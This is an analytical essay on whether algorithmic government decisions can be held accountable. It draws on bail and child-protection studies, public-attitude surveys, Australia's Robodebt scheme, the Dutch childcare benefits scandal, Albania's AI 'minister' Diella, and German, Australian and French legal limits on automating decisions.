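Another argument for algorithms is that they can be more accountable than people. *Algorithms can be more accountable than people*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, considers an agency that wants to know whether it treats a disadvantaged group fairly. If the agency asks an official, she may lie, or she may sincerely but wrongly believe she was fair. With an algorithm, the agency can check whether the algorithm received information about group membership, rerun a case with only that information changed, and compare results across thousands of cases. According to the post, if an algorithm is secret, it is because somebody chose to keep it secret.

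These are large advantages. Suppose an agency reruns its program on 10,000 refused claims, changing only the claimant's nationality, and 300 of the refusals become awards. The agency has found 300 people it may owe money, and it can correct the program for everyone who applies afterwards.

Readers of the post pointed out gaps in the test, since a learning system can infer group membership from other data and a small disadvantage may be very hard to detect. Another reader, John Millington, made a more basic point. He wrote that an algorithm is only as accountable to him as the people who apply it are. If he has no power over them, he can do nothing about the decision, however well he understands it.

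Inspection often depends on someone having a duty to allow it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) quotes the scholar Ng, who argues that American due process law has produced the fullest disclosure of how automated systems work, because it requires governments to justify a system's outputs by disclosing its inputs. Being able to rerun a decision gives a tribunal much better evidence, but it does not determine who must appear before the tribunal or who must pay the 300 claimants.

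### The New York bail study

For years, the best-known evidence that algorithms could make better decisions than officials was a study of bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. Bail was therefore an unusually clean test, because the decision was supposed to rest on a single prediction.

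In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges' decisions to release defendants with a machine-learning system's risk ratings. Their 2017 working paper describes data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained the system on some cases and tested it on others. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the system rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court.

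Nobody could know what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Because cases reached judges more or less at random, the researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If strict judges had simply set a lower bar for jail, those people would have been the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges released. The wide spread of risk suggests that the judges were ranking defendants badly.

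The researchers then simulated jailing defendants in order of predicted risk, using the records of similar people whom judges had released to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. With the same number in jail, failures to appear fell by about 25%. The city could also have jailed about 42% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. The study's headline about reducing crime is easy to misread because its New York results count a failure to appear as a "crime", although the researchers found reductions in other offences too.

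These gains came from a simulation, not a trial. They depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, although judges may have seen something in court that the records left out. The researchers tested this possibility and thought any resulting bias was probably small. They also said they were not proposing to let algorithms decide, and that courts would surely use them as aids.

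The study does not address who should answer for a decision to jail someone, but it makes the case for algorithms hard to dismiss. If the estimate is even half right, about 2,100 of every 10,000 people in jail were there because judges predicted badly, and anyone who wants judges to decide unaided has to be able to justify that to them.

### Judges and social workers who use algorithms

Newer studies mostly examine what happens when officials can see an algorithm's recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied performed worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm.

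A randomised trial in child protection had a much better result. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a sample of 4,681 in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting whether the child would enter foster care. The tool resembles the one in Allegheny County that Frost criticises, but it did not trigger investigations by itself, and the workers could ignore it.

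Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that it drew their attention to other things, such as whether a family's circumstances had changed. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases. Gaps in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged children roughly halved, but those estimates were not statistically significant at the usual thresholds.

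It was legally and practically impossible for the trial to include a group for which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They found that workers with the tool would probably have done better than the algorithm alone. This county's results show that keeping a human decision need not reduce accuracy, but they do not establish a general rule, and the bail overrides suggest that there isn't one. The social workers here seem to have discussed cases with one another, as Frost hoped officials would, drawing on knowledge that was not in the data.

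### What people say they prefer

Survey experiments can describe a human and a machine as performing equally well and ask people which they would choose to make a decision. Bansak and Paulson, in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* (2024), did this with about 9,000 Americans, who chose between pairs of decision-makers for pre-trial release or bank loans. Each profile listed the decision-maker's type and performance, including how often it wrongly turned down white and minority defendants or applicants.

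With performance held constant, respondents preferred humans on average. This preference came from a large group who believed that humans perform better in the real world. A group of roughly equal size believed that algorithms perform better and tended to prefer them, though slightly less strongly. Both groups wanted much the same performance from humans and algorithms. Many respondents who seemed to value a human decision for its own sake may therefore still have doubted the algorithm, despite the performance figures they were given.

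Welfare claimants are warier of AI benefit decisions than other people are. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) surveyed 987 Americans about benefit decisions that an AI would make faster than officials but with more wrongful refusals. Among the 506 who answered from their own point of view, a decision one week faster made up for a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy. Claimants were more averse to the AI than non-claimants in all 36 combinations of speed and accuracy, by 5.9 points on average. The gap ranged from 0.3 to 12.8 points, and only about 100 of the 506 were claimants, so its exact size is uncertain.

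The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes published research on more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. In the British survey, where about half the participants received Universal Credit, many said they would prefer a human caseworker even if the AI were equally fast and accurate. Telling people they could appeal to a human administrator increased their trust only slightly. The appeal might have made more difference if they had disliked the AI mainly because nobody would answer for its decisions, although they may not have believed a hypothetical appeal would work.

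### What attitudes can prove about legitimacy

*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) distinguishes descriptive legitimacy, the public belief Abiri writes about, from prescriptive legitimacy, a government's entitlement to obedience. Surveys measure only descriptive legitimacy, so finding that the public trusts or dislikes computers cannot settle whether using one wrongs anybody.

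Political scientists also separate input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' influence over those who govern, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving problems well. Engel describes a laboratory experiment that tested which of the two people value. Participants earned money through a tedious task and paid 30% of it in tax, which went to an organisation from a list. They could pay extra for a say in choosing the organisation, and they paid more when they got more influence. Engel and the other experimenters concluded that participants wanted influence mainly to send the money where they wished, rather than out of a taste for input legitimacy, because most of them believed, correctly, that other people would choose according to their own preferences.

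Some people who say they want a human official may likewise be trying to get a better result. According to Engel, attitudes also vary with the context, and designers can change them, so a survey taken this year may be a poor guide to what people will accept in ten years.

Attitudes still matter to a government in other ways. In the Max Planck research, the more people resented AI in welfare decisions, the less they trusted governments that used it. People who did not receive benefits also overestimated how far claimants trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A minister who relies on average opinion may misjudge the people her system will affect. These are reasons to consult claimants and expect trouble, but they would apply equally to an unpopular decision that the state had every right to make.

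### An absolute bar or a reason to be weighed

Someone who accepts the accountability objection still has to decide whether it forbids automation absolutely, whatever the benefits, or is a reason against automation that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Germany's Constitutional Court applied an absolute bar of this kind in 2006, in a case Huq mentions, when it struck down a law allowing the state to shoot down a hijacked plane. The court held that the state would be treating the people on board as objects and depriving them of their rights, which could not be justified by the number of lives it might save on the ground.

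Accountability is hard to defend as an absolute bar to algorithmic decisions, because an official who refuses a valid claim also wrongs citizens. Parliament granted the carer's supplement in their name, so the refusal departs from what they authorised. An absolute bar implies that it is always worse for a computer to refuse someone correctly than for an answerable official to refuse someone who is entitled to the money. Few people would believe that about an ordinary benefit claim.

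Keeping human decision-makers can mean considerably more errors. If officials get 8% of claims wrong and a system gets 2% wrong, keeping officials means 6,000 more wrong decisions in every 100,000. If half of those are wrongful refusals, 3,000 more people go without money they are legally entitled to, at least until they appeal. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning system for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from residents and went back to human judgement, and then found far fewer of the defective pipes.

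Weighing accountability against other reasons does not make it a risk-based justification. Suppose officials get 8% of claims wrong and the system gets 7.9% wrong. A legislature concerned only with errors would prefer the system. A legislature that also values an answerable official might keep the officials, because doing so adds only 100 wrong decisions per 100,000. It might switch if the system's error rate fell to 2%, because keeping the officials would then add 6,000. It would value accountability as much as before, but that might not justify so many more errors.

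A legislature could also let each claimant choose between a human and an automated decision. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Coglianese discusses, said people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative where appropriate. If the state owes an answer only to the claimant, she can presumably waive it in return for a faster or more accurate decision. If the state also owes the answer to the political community, as Lazar argues, her consent is not enough. To choose well, she would also need the office to tell her the error rates of both options, since people disagree so much about which performs better.

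Even when the benefits of automation outweigh the loss of accountability, the state still has a duty to provide as much accountability as it reasonably can. If I break a promise to meet a friend because I have to take a child to hospital, I do the right thing but still owe the friend an explanation. Similarly, an office that automates its decisions because this spares thousands of people a wrongful refusal should still give each refused claimant an official who can explain the decision and reopen it. On a purely risk-based justification, the office would need this official only if she prevented enough harm to justify her salary.

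## Tracing who answered in three real schemes

An agency can nearly always name somebody who is in charge of its computer system. It is harder to establish whether that person really answers for the system's decisions. Four questions help:

1. Who authorised the scheme?
2. Who could stop it?
3. Who had to explain each decision to the person it affected?
4. Who bore the consequences when it went wrong?

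Job titles alone cannot settle these questions. A minister who signs a proposal has authorised very little if the proposal leaves out how the scheme works. An ombudsman is unlikely to stop a scheme that officials have misdescribed. A government can pay a huge compensation bill without anyone explaining a single decision.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

"Robodebt" is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, the system spread the year's pay equally over the fortnights and treated any amount above what the person had reported for a fortnight as undeclared income. It then asked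 the person to prove otherwise. If they failed to, the government demanded the money back.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. In a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less half of any earnings above $100. Her pay for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. Someone who really earned $1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to only $50, so although she owes nothing, the system calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes $5,850.

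Her pattern of work was common. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that about 783,000 people were receiving Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, at the start of the 2015–16 financial year. About 500,000 joined during the year, and 325,000 left.

Officials used averaging more sparingly before Robodebt. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer would usually contact the recipient, seek information from third parties such as employers, and use an average only if that search failed. Robodebt removed the officer's search and applied the average to people who did not respond. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the system moved the burden of proving whether a debt existed from the benefits agency to the recipients. Some had to account for wages from as far back as 2010.

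The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It collected more than $750 million of that money, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

### Who authorised Robodebt

Ministers formally authorised the scheme. On 25 March 2015 the cabinet committee that controls spending approved it as part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The proposal did not mention averaging and stated that the scheme would not change how the government assessed income.

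The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, devised the scheme. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had at first advised that the plan would need a change in the law. NACC found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, deliberately misled Social Services officials by telling them that the revised plan would not use averaging. He also deleted the reference to averaging from the proposal.

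NACC's other findings show that the scheme's approval depended on more than one official's deception. By the time the committee met, at least two of the Social Services officials knew that the plan used averaging and had come to believe it was lawful. The Department of Finance must also have known about the averaging, because the expected savings depended on it. Nobody obtained competent independent legal advice. NACC thinks such advice would very probably have prevented the committee from approving the scheme without a new law. Several departments had signed off on the proposal, and each could assume that another had settled the legal question.

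### Who could have stopped Robodebt

The best opportunity came in January 2017, when Human Services paused the scheme after public criticism and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. The Ombudsman questioned the right people but relied on them to answer truthfully, and the NACC found that one of them, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled him. He concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law, and averaging resumed in August.

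From 2017, some tribunal members set aside debts because averaged income could not prove them. The department did not appeal, so these cases never reached a court whose ruling would have bound it, and it went on averaging everyone else's income. A claimant who appealed could therefore have her own debt set aside without changing the scheme.

The people inside the department who noticed the problem had too little power to stop it. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the federal civil service, said in a 2024 statement that front-line staff and junior officers had properly raised concerns but nobody listened. The scheme continued until September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of it were unlawful. That November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it decided to reduce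 existing debts of this kind to zero, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

### Who explained the debts

For most recipients, nobody answered for the debt, and the system prompted them for an explanation instead. Recipients who telephoned might reach a member of staff, but the only reason staff could give for the debt was the average, which doesn't show what they had earned in a particular fortnight.

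Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, told reporters that in 2017 the benefits agency took $11,500 from her bank account without warning, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. She had just finished maternity leave and could not afford medical care for her daughter. Before taking the money, the agency owed her an official who could tell her which fortnights she had supposedly misreported and on what evidence.

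### What happened to the people responsible

In July 2023, a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as the Australian Government's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* recalls. In a sealed chapter of its report, it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. After hundreds of complaints, NACC's inspector found this decision flawed because its commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains. A new investigation began in April 2025 and reported in March 2026.

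The Public Service Commission held its own inquiry, which found in September 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times. It named only the two former department heads.

| Person | Position | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | Senior manager, Human Services | Serious corrupt conduct | Already retired; NACC did not refer the case to prosecutors |
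| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Serious corrupt conduct | Already retired; NACC did not refer the case to prosecutors |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services | 12 breaches of the code; no corrupt conduct | No sanction possible after leaving office |
| Renée Leon | Later head of Human Services | 13 breaches of the code | No sanction possible after leaving office |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | No corrupt conduct | None from NACC |
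| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | No corrupt conduct | None from NACC |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services in 2015, later prime minister | No corrupt conduct | None from NACC |

Withnell and Wilson avoided prosecution because their key admissions to the NACC are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the other evidence was too weak. For the next five years, Campbell and Leon must disclose their breaches, if asked, when they seek public service work. Leon, who had become a university vice-chancellor, said she stood by what she had done to end the scheme, according to The Nightly's *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code*. Four of the other ten public servants were still in their jobs. The inquiry recommended sanctions such as reprimands, fines and demotions for all four, though one retired first.

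Australia had plenty of forums, and they eventually established much of what happened. But they took so long that most of the people they criticised had left. De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

The two main inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission held that he knew averaging was central to the plan and that officials had said it required a new law, so he should have asked why the final proposal stated that it didn't. NACC thought he had no reason to ask. In the weeks before the budget, the cabinet committee sat for four to six hours at a time, worked mainly from summaries, and treated the department heads' signatures as a guarantee. NACC reasoned that if Morrison had asked, officials would probably have assured him that the scheme was lawful. Morrison welcomed the result in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt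 Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026).

NACC's reasoning makes it harder to argue that a minister can simply answer for a machine. NACC restates the convention of ministerial responsibility, but it also finds that ministers had neither the time nor, in most cases, the ability to check whether a proposal needed legislation. Morrison had moved to another post before the scheme expanded in 2016, and several ministers succeeded him. Voters re-elected the government in 2019, while Robodebt was running, and removed it in 2022, after the scheme had ended, but both elections were about many other things.

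Taxpayers bore most of the financial consequences. An earlier settlement paid out about $112 million, and the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people will share the $475 million, an average of $3,800 each, and those who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, over three times what it collected.

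### Whether human decisions would have prevented Robodebt

Robodebt failed in three different ways. It was inaccurate because averaging income gives wrong results for people with irregular earnings. It was unlawful because the law required the government to establish a person's income for each fortnight, which an average could not do even when the total was right. And it lacked accountability because no official had to justify a debt before the government demanded payment, and some of those who had to justify the scheme gave false or incomplete accounts of it.

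The accountability failure matters here mainly because it allowed the other two failures to continue for more than four years. If the system had used actual fortnightly payslips and parliament had approved it, most of the injustice would not have occurred. Recipients could still have complained that they had nobody to question, but few people would have demanded a royal commission over that. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence that accountability helps to find errors, but much weaker evidence that citizens are owed it even when there are no errors.

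The scheme is also poor evidence about artificial intelligence. People chose the rule, which divides one number by another, and anyone could check the calculation by hand. If the department had hired thousands of clerks and told them to average everyone's income, the clerks would have produced the same false debts, so a law that merely required a human to make each decision would have changed little.

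The old compliance officers did better because they had to look for evidence and were too few to process hundreds of thousands of cases. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission saw the removal of the human element as a key factor in the harm. That seems right if "the human element" means an official who investigates and can drop the case, rather than one who only signs the letter.

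### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office pays working parents an allowance towards childcare and can later reclaim it. From 2013 it used a learning system called the risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to be incorrect. Officials then reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials, Frost observes, did not know why the model had flagged an application, so they could not have told a parent.

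A high score did not create a debt by itself. The ruinous sums came mostly from the office's reading of the law, under which a parent lost the whole allowance if she could not prove she had paid her full share of the costs. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the state pays €9,000 and the parent €1,000, but she can prove only €800 of her payments. The office would reclaim all €9,000. If it had reduced the allowance in proportion to the costs she could prove, she would have owed €180.

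The model selected only some of the families. Investigators also treated whole groups of parents as suspects for using a particular childminding agency. If the office decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it normally refused them an ordinary repayment plan.

Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 30,000. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. More than a thousand children from affected families went into care at some point, though it is uncertain how often the scandal caused this.

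### Who answered for the Dutch scandal

Authority for the scheme was spread widely. Parliament passed the strict law and pressed ministers to be tough on fraud. The tax office chose the model and the harshest reading of the law, and ministers let the scheme continue.

Several people and institutions could have stopped it. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years and changed its position only in October 2019. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote that the office had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensating families that year. When parents asked for their files, some received pages that officials had largely blacked out.

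The political consequences were much greater than in Australia. The junior finance minister responsible for the tax office resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. On 15 January 2021 Mark Rutte's entire cabinet resigned. Lodewijk Asscher, social affairs minister in the previous cabinet, had resigned as Labour Party leader the day before.

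These resignations are evidence against the claim that automation makes political accountability impossible. The chain of accountability from the tax office through ministers to parliament worked, although late, and ministers accepted responsibility for a scheme that few of them had understood.

The consequences were still limited. An election was due in March 2021 anyway, and most ministers stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party won the most seats, and he led the next government too. Prosecutors decided not to charge the tax office, which had immunity as part of the state. The data protection regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but that only moved public money from one part of the state to another.

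A mother also could not learn from the resignations why the office had singled her out, or whether her missing €200 had justified reclaiming €9,000. Years later, many families were still waiting for their cases to be resolved.

### Accuracy and accountability in the Dutch case

The use of nationality was unlawful, and it would have been wrong even if it had improved the model's predictions. The highest administrative court regarded the all-or-nothing rule as correct until October 2019, so reclaiming €9,000 over a missing €200 was not an error by the legal standard of the time. A perfectly accurate system would have imposed the rule more reliably and on more families, and its low error rate would have looked like success.

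A requirement that humans decide would not have been enough either. People reviewed the flagged applications and calculated the debts, and judges upheld them. A judge who accepted the strict rule could explain a decision well without helping the parent. An answerable official protects people only if the rules allow her to depart from a harsh result or oblige her to report it to someone who can change the rules.

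In the introduction to *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book about AI in public administration, Vinge and Fjaestad argue that most AI scandals have come from democratic institutions that were unprepared for algorithms or did not take responsibility for them, rather than from the technology itself. This fits the Dutch case well, but the model also mattered. Without it, the office would have had to give some reason for choosing a family, even if only to itself, and a rule that officials should suspect foreigners would have been easier to recognise as discrimination.

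*AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) takes a more favourable view of how institutions responded to discriminatory benefit systems in the Netherlands and elsewhere. It says they could find out how the systems had reached their results, explain to citizens that AI had been involved, and remove the systems. In the childcare cases, investigators could do this afterwards, but the parents had nobody who could do it for them when the debts arrived.

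### The separate case of SyRI

People often confuse the childcare scandal with SyRI (System Risk Indication), a separate Dutch system that combined data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The authorities used SyRI in particular neighbourhoods. It did not decide childcare allowances, and the tax office's risk classification model was not part of it.

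The Hague District Court ruled against SyRI on 5 February 2020, almost a year before the cabinet resigned. It held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the system was too opaque for anyone to check. The judges did not need to establish how many people, if any, SyRI had wrongly accused. The government did not appeal.

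It was therefore clearer who could stop SyRI than who could stop Robodebt. Campaigners could challenge the whole SyRI system in court, while Australian claimants mostly had to contest their own debts. In *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) attribute part of the difference to Australia having no federal human rights charter for the Robodebt litigation to rely on.

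The judgment only partly supports the accountability objection. Like the Israeli prison judgment, it did not depend on an estimate of harm. But it did not require human officials to choose whom to investigate, since a more transparent system with better safeguards might have satisfied the court.

### What Diella has done

Albania's government claims to have gone further than either country. Diella began in early 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as an AI minister that would oversee public tenders and reduce corruption.

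The corruption he wanted to solve was a real problem. Brojka cites figures showing that 30 former senior officials had faced prosecution in corruption cases and that courts had convicted ten officials. Albania already had identifiable people who were legally accountable for tenders, and some of them were corrupt. A citizen might reasonably prefer a machine free of corruption to a minister who answers to parliament but takes bribes.

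But Diella does not seem to have replaced anyone. In May 2026, Brojka described its role in procurement as political communication bordering on public relations. AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, was expected to buy a different AI system for tenders. Brojka asked AKSHI which institution would be liable if such a system malfunctioned, but had received no reply.

The 2024 changes to the procurement law already allow AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions, suspend and restart a tender when a bidder complains, and monitor contracts, but they do not make anyone responsible for monitoring the AI. Brojka also warns that a system trained on past tenders could learn to favour the firms that won them through hidden corruption. A losing bidder would find such results harder to challenge because they would look neutral.

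Applying the four questions to Diella turns up little to trace. Rama introduced it, and a presidential decree made him responsible for it, so he is also the obvious person to stop it. There is no sign that Diella has awarded a tender, so nobody has had to explain an award or face consequences for one. Diella therefore provides no evidence on whether an AI minister is more or less accurate than a human. The accountability gap is also still hypothetical, but it will become serious if the government starts using a system for real tenders before it settles who must defend the results.

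### The Albanian ruling

Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026).

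The court's announcement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) prints in full, considers three ways in which the court might have had jurisdiction and rejects each of them:

- The court can review general rules. It held that the disputed wording might affect the prime minister individually but did not create new powers or structures, so it was not a general rule.
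- The court can settle disputes between branches of government over their powers. The 39 members were not a party to any such dispute, and nobody had directly infringed their own powers.
- The court can examine whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office. It found that, whatever the decrees called Diella, no actual office-holder was involved.

The decrees remain in force largely because the court thought they did much less than the opposition claimed. The court did not rule that an AI system can be a minister, and its finding that Diella is not a constitutional office-holder suggests that one cannot.

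The court also stated more broadly that using AI cannot change the constitutional and legal order for exercising public powers, for responsibility or for accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. It derived this principle from the rule of law and did not mention error rates, so its accountability objection would apply equally to a more accurate Diella.

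The principle's requirements are less clear. Suppose an Albanian agency lets a system choose the winning bid and sends out the result without anyone reading it. The agency still holds the power to award the contract. The award could be invalid because the agency never exercised that power, and a losing bidder could then insist that an official decide again. Or the award could be valid as the agency's own decision, in which case she could only demand that the agency justify the system's choice. The court did not have to choose between these readings, because Diella had not awarded anything.

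## Choosing which decisions to reserve and how to write the limit

A legislature that wants to reserve some decisions for officials needs a test that staff can apply before they switch a system on. The Albanian court's principle that a tool cannot take over public powers is too general for this, because a benefits office could not use it to work out which letters it may send without an official reading them. Existing laws mostly test whether the law leaves the decision-maker a choice, whether the system can rewrite its own rules, whether a person took part, or how much harm the decision could do.

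### Germany's line at discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an agency fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of judgement". A margin of judgement is the leeway German courts allow officials on questions that a court cannot easily reopen, such as the mark for an oral exam.

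The section does not mention accuracy. It would exclude even a system that chose better than officials, so it makes most sense as a limit based on accountability.

The limit in section 35a covers a decision to revoke a grant that the recipient used for the wrong purpose, because the same Act provides that the agency "may" revoke it. It doesn't cover some judgements that are just as personal. German trade law requires the authorities to ban an "unreliable" trader from business if the public needs protection, so they have no discretion over the ban. They also have no margin of judgement, because the courts decide for themselves who is unreliable. Section 35a would therefore let parliament automate the decision on whether a trader is reliable.

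In Germany, tax and social benefits have their own procedural codes, and neither repeats section 35a's express bar on automating discretionary decisions. Both allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a free-text field on her return. The benefits code requires the office to consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the automated procedure would miss. Unlike section 35a, these rules give the individual some control over when a person reads her file.

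Reserving discretionary decisions for people also does not prevent errors in how a rule is programmed. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to the Australian Senate, cites an audit of the computer system that calculates the country's pension rates. The auditors estimated that pensioners received $1.33 billion too little and $3.67 billion too much between July 2021 and June 2024. Calculating a pension rate normally involves no discretion, so the German test would have allowed the system.

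### Turning a discretion into a rule

Australia has no general statute on automated decisions, but its Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) treats discretion as a reason for caution. According to OPC, a system that makes decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority, and Senate committees check whether that authority covers discretionary decisions. By 2024 parliament had passed 46 provisions giving such authority.

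In 2026 Australia went further for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for about 774,000 people. Parliament passed an amending Act on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The Act lets the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme use computers for decisions that involve discretion or evaluative judgement. Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent for this power in Australian law.

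The power is limited to cases that fixed rules can settle. Under the bill as it stood in July, the chief executive must first publish a "standard operating procedure", according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). This might provide that the answer is always yes in circumstances A to D and always no in E to H. A program must be able to detect each circumstance objectively, and a person decides every other case. For example, the computer could approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's existing plan. The Senate made further changes in August, but none of those listed in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) concerns automation.

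So the chief executive, rather than the computer, really exercises the discretion, and does so in advance for a whole class of cases. A similar problem arises in American law even where no computer is involved. Legal Theory Blog's *Feinzig on Closing Adjudicative Discretion* (2026) introduces an article by Joshua Feinzig on whether an agency can turn a "may" that Congress gave it into a "must". Feinzig regards the question as old but poorly understood, and newly urgent because politicians want to suppress officials' discretion in areas such as immigration.

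The force of the accountability objection depends largely on whether the procedure approves or refuses claims. If it approves a wheelchair cushion, the chief executive can explain why she thought such claims should be approved, and the participant has no complaint. But if a statute lets the agency accept late claims and the procedure always refuses them, a woman who was late because she was in intensive care would be refused by a chief executive who never considered that circumstance. The chief executive could give a reason for the rule, but not for refusing this woman's claim.

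Brennan and colleagues would therefore generally ban automating discretion, except where it clearly benefits the person affected. They point out that refusals need more human oversight, and that every example in the original memorandum was a refusal. The revised version includes the equipment approvals.

A rule of "automatic yes, human no" provides an answerable official to the people most likely to want one, but it has gaps. If a man asks for 20 hours of help a week and the system awards 12, the decision both grants him help and refuses him 8 hours. And if the state owes an account to the whole political community, as Lazar argues, somebody must answer for the awards too, although an auditor could do that without reading every file.

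### France's line at systems that change their own rules

France made its first rule of this kind in its data protection law of 6 January 1978, after an outcry over a government plan to link files on citizens. The original text barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions that assessed behaviour could use such processing, but not as their only basis.

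An official could consult a computer profile as long as she also considered something else, but a judge could not base a decision on it at all. The rule bars a judge from sentencing a burglar partly on a score for his likelihood of reoffending, however accurate the score. It doesn't cover a program that suggests damages for a broken leg from past awards, because that program doesn't assess anyone's personality. The rule seems to rest much more on accountability than on risk, since neither part of it depends on how often the computer is wrong.

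In 2018 the French parliament relaxed the rule for government offices, and a group of senators challenged the change. They argued that an office relying solely on an algorithm would give up its power to assess individual cases. The Constitutional Council rejected this argument in decision 2018-765 DC, reasoning that the office would still be applying rules and criteria it had defined in advance.

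The Council relied on several safeguards. The office must tell people that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain its main features. If it cannot explain them without revealing protected secrets, it may not base the decision solely on the algorithm. An official who hears an administrative appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone either. Wholly automated decisions may not use sensitive data, such as health records.

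The office must also keep control of the algorithm and its development so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how it handled her case. The Council concluded that an algorithm may not be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without the office's control and approval.

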